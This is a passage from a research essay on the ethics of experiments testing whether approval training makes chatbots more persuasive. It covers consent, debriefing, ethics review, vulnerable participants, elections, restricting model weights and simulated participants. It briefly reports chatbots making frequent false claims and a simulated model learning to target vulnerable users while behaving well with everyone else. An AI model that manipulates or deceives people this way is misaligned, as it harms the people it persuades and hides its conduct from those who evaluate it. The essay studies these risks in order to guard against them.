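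The covert experiment also taught the researchers less than they hoped. A delta is a user's public statement that their view has changed, and does not show how much it changed or for how long. The researchers excluded posts that users later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061, and the replies may have affected which posts users deleted. They randomly assigned posts among the three kinds of AI reply, but not between AI and human replies. Profiling users, perhaps the most intrusive step, raised the success rate by about one percentage point, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A covert experiment on transfer would have the same problems, because researchers cannot ask people for ratings before and after a conversation, or contact them a month later, without revealing the study.

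### What consent costs in realism

The Zurich draft correctly notes that paid participants know somebody is observing them and may behave differently. How much this matters depends on what they know. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a prominent AI label did not reduce a chatbot's influence, so researchers lose little by disclosing that participants will talk to an AI. They lose more by disclosing that it may try to persuade them, since the warnings that Orchinik and Rand tested roughly halved attitude change. If a consent form did the same to a transfer effect, detecting it would take at least four times as many participants.

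Researchers have compromised between full disclosure and secrecy in several ways. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) obtained informed consent but did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) reports a study in which the chatbot had a hidden incentive to steer the participant. The researchers treated this as authorised deception, which usually means that people agree in advance to researchers withholding some details. They limited the conversations to everyday requests whose potential harms were neither extreme nor illegal, and revealed the incentive at the end.

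*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes a study that covered a riskier topic but was more open with participants. They knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate.

A transfer experiment could follow this last example. The consent form would tell participants that they will discuss public policy with a chatbot, that it may be one-sided or wrong, and that the researchers will explain the full purpose later. The researchers would withhold only the hypothesis and the training arm, and concealing the arm is no different from not telling a patient whether a pill is a placebo. Everyone would read the same form, so any wariness it caused would affect all the arms. That wariness would probably make a real transfer effect look smaller, and would be less likely to create a false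 one.

A conversation can remain natural in some respects even when participants have consented to an experiment. Participants in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues could stop after two turns and keep their fee, but on average they continued for seven. The researchers still doubt that many people would sustain such demanding political discussions outside a survey. An experiment with consenting participants can measure how a conversation affects them, but not how many people would choose to have one.

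Researchers should publish the exact wording of the consent form, because a summary can leave it unclear what people knew. In the ethics statement of *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) write that they told participants after the experiment that their conversation partner had been a language model. In an appendix, they write that participants knew beforehand that they would debate an AI system.

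### Whether a debriefing undoes the change

After most experiments that conceal something, researchers debrief participants by explaining what they hid and correcting anything false, but this does not always work. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard gave people false scores on an unfamiliar task, then told them that the scores had been chosen in advance and at random. People given good scores still rated their own ability higher than people given bad scores did. A longer debriefing, which also explained how such impressions can persist after the evidence for them has been discredited, generally corrected the mistaken self-assessments.

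Political opinions could be harder to restore than beliefs about a fake test score, which people have no reason to hold once they learn the score was fake. Someone who learns that a chatbot was instructed to argue for a bus subsidy may still remember a good argument for the subsidy, and the chatbot's bias doesn't make that argument any worse.

Recent AI studies have tried to make their debriefings thorough. In the conspiracy experiments, everyone who talked with a chatbot that promoted a conspiracy theory had to complete a structured correction before leaving. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations about feminism, reports showing participants the chatbot's instructions afterwards and giving them further resources on the subject. Showing the instructions seems sensible, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who saw them before a conversation changed their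 views only half as much.

However, participants can complete a debriefing without changing their minds back. The conversations that Costello and colleagues designed to correct conspiracy beliefs reduced them by only about 20%. Beliefs that a chatbot created ten minutes earlier may be easier to remove than ones people have held for years, but researchers should measure this, for example by asking for a third attitude rating after the debriefing. If an opinion rose from 50 to 59 during the conversation and fell to 53 after the debriefing, two thirds of the change would have disappeared. Some of that reversal might be insincere, though, because people who have just learned that a chatbot tried to influence them may want to seem unaffected.

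A debriefing may also have to correct many false claims. In the most persuasive conditions of the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI made an average of 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. That is between six and seven false claims per person, compared with about one in the average condition. Telling participants only that the chatbot may have made mistakes would leave them guessing which claims to discard. A better debriefing would list the claims from each person's conversation that failed an automated check and link to a reliable source for each correction.

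### Following people up without leaving them misinformed

If an effective debriefing corrects participants' beliefs on the first day, researchers can no longer measure how long those beliefs would have lasted. Suppose 40% of a persuasive effect would normally survive for a month, but a debriefing immediately removes 60% of it. If the rest fades at the usual rate, only 16% of the original effect will remain. A transfer effect of 2 percentage points would then shrink to 0.32 points instead of 0.8, and detecting it would take about six times as many people. If participants who liked their chatbot were also more inclined to ignore the debriefing, the follow-up would partly measure how much each arm ignored it. Delaying the debriefing until after the follow-up would avoid these problems, but it would leave participants uncorrected for a month or more.

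Researchers can reduce the harm by choosing issues on which a changed opinion can do little damage, such as whether the United States should keep the penny, one of the ten issues that Dalmiere and colleagues used. But opinions on minor issues may be unusually easy to change, so the result might not apply to issues like abortion or immigration.

Balancing the sides a chatbot argues protects the public more than it protects participants. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o write four stances on each of many policy topics, two leaning liberal and two conservative, and then removed inappropriate ones by hand. A transfer experiment would go further by randomly assigning the side on every issue. For each person the chatbot persuades to favor a higher tax, it should move another about as far toward opposing it. The experiment would then not push overall opinion in either direction, but both people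 would still have changed their minds because of it.

Restricting chatbots to true claims would remove the clearest harm. In an earlier test by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling a model to invent facts did not make it significantly more persuasive, so accurate models might still persuade people well. But a model told to be truthful can still make false claims, and checking every claim before the participant sees it would slow the conversation. If approval training works partly by teaching models to make confident false claims, blocking them would also make the experiment underestimate the effect. Researchers could apply the restriction to half the participants in each arm and see how much of the transfer effect remains.

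Debriefing a random tenth of participants on the first day, and everyone else after the follow-up, would show how well the debriefing works without much loss of precision. In the follow-up planned earlier, 26,000 people return after a month. Comparing the 2,600 debriefed early with the other 23,400 would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.2 pp. Roughly 3 pp of the chatbots' total effect should remain by then, so the researchers could tell whether the debriefing had removed a substantial part of it. People would also have less reason to pretend they had changed their minds back, since the early debriefing would come a month before this rating.

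At the end, participants could have a second conversation in which a chatbot corrects the false claims they heard and presents the best case for the other side, so that they can make an informed choice. The chatbot should not try to return them to their first rating, because on a contested issue their first opinion was not necessarily right, and they may have found good reasons to abandon it.

A correction at the end of the follow-up survey won't reach people who skip the survey. In the same plan, that would be about 11,200 of the 37,200 recruits. Researchers should therefore message the debriefing to every recruit on a fixed date. They should correct some false claims immediately, such as those about medicines or how to vote, even if this means losing participants' follow-up data.

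With these precautions, a one-month delay in correcting people seems defensible if the issues are ordinary policy questions. Leaving people uncorrected for six months is harder to justify, so the longer measurement should probably use only conversations in which the automated check found no serious errors. The results would then apply only to those kinds of conversations.

### Ethics review

Researchers do not always submit persuasion experiments to an ethics board. Dalmiere and colleagues wrote that theirs did not need review because it consisted of questionnaires "without any intervention on human participants". But they randomly assigned people to read texts written to change their opinions, which was the intervention the experiment tested. More than 500 participants read texts by models trained on conspiracy websites.

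The danger was probably small. The texts were about issues such as online learning and space exploration, participants gave consent twice, and the researchers debriefed them fully. A board might well have approved the study quickly. But the statement names no board that agreed with the classification, and researchers are poorly placed to judge the risks of their own work. By contrast, a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), not the researchers, classed the conspiracy experiments as exempt.

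Hackenburg and colleagues obtained three approvals for their 2025 study, from a departmental ethics committee at Oxford, a research assurance board at the UK AI Security Institute and the same MIT committee. Several members of the team worked at these institutions, which probably explains why there were three. The approvals add less protection than their number suggests, and one came from a board within a government body that employed several of the researchers. Still, separate committees are likely to notice different problems, and a team would find it harder to ignore three committees than one.

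The Zurich case suggests that what a committee can enforce matters more than whether a paper reports its approval. It also suggests that a committee needs to see the treatment participants will actually receive. According to the moderators, the Zurich researchers cited a provision that let them apply for approval of a group of studies before settling the details of each one.

Nobody knows how the models in an approval training experiment will behave until training ends, so a committee that approves "a conversation with a chatbot trained on user ratings" may be approving something quite different from the chatbot that results. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a model trained this way learned to target a small vulnerable group while behaving well with everyone else.

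The committee should therefore review the experiment in two stages. It would first review the training plan, the issues and the consent form. The researchers would then give it sample conversations from every trained model, including some with testers who act distressed, gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Recruitment would begin only after the committee approved the models. Any change to the models or their instructions would require new approval, and someone outside the team should have the power to stop the experiment.

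### Vulnerable participants and elections

Researchers who recruit through a survey company can limit an experiment to adults, ask about recent distress and leave out topics such as suicide or eating disorders. They can also have software end a conversation and offer sources of help if a participant mentions self-harm. The Zurich team could do none of this and could only guess who was reading their comments.

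If approval training mainly increases a model's influence over lonely or dependent people, an experiment that excludes them will find little effect. A reasonable compromise is to include mildly vulnerable people, such as those who are moderately lonely, but only in conversations about low-risk policy questions. Researchers could study more dangerous combinations of vulnerability and topic with testers playing vulnerable users. That would show whether a model tries to exploit vulnerable people, but not how much such people would change their beliefs.

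Elections raise a different concern because people whose opinions change may cast votes they can't take back. The largest experiment planned here would have only 57 participants for each of the UK's 650 parliamentary constituencies, and randomly assigning sides would cancel out most of its influence, so it is very unlikely to change a national result. But a few dozen votes could decide a small local referendum. News of a secretly trained political chatbot would also damage trust, even if the chatbot had no effect on the result.

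Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) collected their data between 4 December 2024 and 12 May 2025, a period that included local elections in England. Their study covered general policy and excluded topics that named individual people. A transfer experiment should do the same, exclude any measure that is about to go to a vote, and complete every debriefing well before polling day. Avoiding campaign periods would also improve the data, since political news makes opinions fluctuate between the first survey and the follow-up.

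### Who may use the persuasive models

The positive control requires researchers to build models that are good at changing minds. The pilot and main test planned earlier would produce 13 such models. If approval training transfers to persuasion, the models in the approval arm could also be useful to a propagandist.

Sharing the materials needed to replicate these experiments can also help people misuse them. Hackenburg and colleagues made their code and replication materials public, but warned that their method could let people with limited computing power build highly persuasive systems. Their reward model is harder to copy than an open one because they trained it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which does not let customers download the weights. Dalmiere and colleagues describe persuasive fine-tuning as effective and relatively lightweight, and warn that persuasive text could be used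 in manipulation or disinformation campaigns.

The earlier advice to publish everything from experiments on open models should therefore not apply to the belief-change arm. The researchers could release that arm's training code and results but keep the model weights on a secure server, where other scientists could test them under supervision. The researchers should log every use and delete the weights once an independent team has checked the findings.

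Keeping the weights secret has limited value, since a training run on a small model costs less than £1,000 at the prices assumed earlier. Data showing which replies changed people's minds are scarcer. Hackenburg and colleagues needed more than 56,000 conversations to train their reward model. Researchers should protect such data at least as carefully as the models, for example by publishing the attitude ratings without the text of the conversations. Other scientists could then still check the main analysis, but would need permission to study the arguments.

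### Simulated participants

Language models used in place of human participants cannot be harmed in the ways described above, and they cost much less. However, it is unclear whether they respond to persuasion as people do.

Moore and colleagues developed PersuasionTrace, a system for comparing simulated belief change with real belief change. Their analysis covers 255 conversations between people and GPT-5, in which the two debated and most of the people rated their belief before the conversation, after every message, and at the end. In about half of 84 of the recorded patterns, belief hardly changed. In the rest, it moved sharply early on and then drifted partly back.

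The researchers then built a simulated person around a Bayesian network, a set of beliefs whose probabilities affect one another. One language model breaks each persuasive message into separate claims, the network updates the probabilities, and a language model writes the reply. The researchers compared this simulator with a language model told only to act as the participant, and with one whose prompt also described how the beliefs were related.

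| Source of the responses | Human-likeness score (0 to 100) | Error in reproducing a person's final beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 80.0 | 0.151 |
| Bayesian network | 81.3 | 0.143 |
| Language model told how the beliefs are related | 64.2 | 0.145 |
| Plain language model | 64.7 | 0.145 |

The scores in the first column came from a language model, GPT-5.4, which judged whether a conversation looked human. The Bayesian network's apparent success there doesn't show that it can predict what a particular person would come to believe.

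The second column tests prediction more directly, by comparing each result with that of a real person who started with similar beliefs. All the simulators came slightly closer than other people did. A simulator can reduce its error by varying less than people do, so this result doesn't show that the simulators were more humanlike than real people. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, always guessing the average gives a typical error 29% smaller than using another person's outcome. The test also covered only one issue, and Moore and colleagues call it a pilot signal.

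Their most important result for a transfer experiment is that the ranking of persuaders depended on the simulated listener. They tested five leading models and a naive persuader that only repeated a sentence stating that the proposition was true or false. The naive persuader ranked second of six against the plain simulator, first against the simulator with the extra description, and last against the Bayesian network. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition moved the plain simulator's belief by 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than 0.01. Researchers who used the plain simulator to compare training arms could easily misjudge which arm was more persuasive.

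PersuArena, the simulated environment in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, models resistance in more detail. Each simulated person has a hidden profile with one of four sources of resistance: a firm belief, a threat to their identity, a dislike of pressure, or mixed feelings. The 120 test scenarios range from a hospital changing its treatment rules to disputes in personal relationships. The instructions also include rules from psychological theory, such as that a simulated person should become permanently resistant to a strategy if the persuader uses it more than twice without progress.

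Such rules make the conversations less predictable, but they also partly determine the results. A model that persuades through repetition will do badly in PersuArena because its designers decided that repetition should fail. The paper reports no evaluation with human participants and no human check that the profiles are realistic, and it does not claim human-level fidelity. The results also depended on which language model played the listener. The same trained persuader won full agreement from GPT-5.6 Luna in 75% of conversations, from Qwen3-14B in 52%, and from Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45%.

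Simulated participants have a further weakness in studies of approval training, because the chatbots that usually play them have had approval training themselves. They may share the preferences of the model they are judging, or agree with it only because they have learned to be agreeable. Either could produce an apparent transfer effect that would not occur with human participants.

Researchers could validate a simulator by checking whether it ranks the training arms in the same order as human participants do, but they would have to run the human experiment first. There is also an ethical limit to how good a simulator they should release. Moore and colleagues note that a faithful simulator could help optimise manipulation, since a developer could use it to train a persuasive model without recruiting anybody.

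Simulations are still worth running before any human takes part. They can expose models that refuse to argue, instructions that reveal the hypothesis and conversations that turn abusive, and they can give the ethics committee thousands of transcripts to sample. Researchers can also use them to find and drop issues that regularly draw dangerous advice from a model. A training arm that does no better than the others with simulated people should stay in the experiment, because it may do better with real people.
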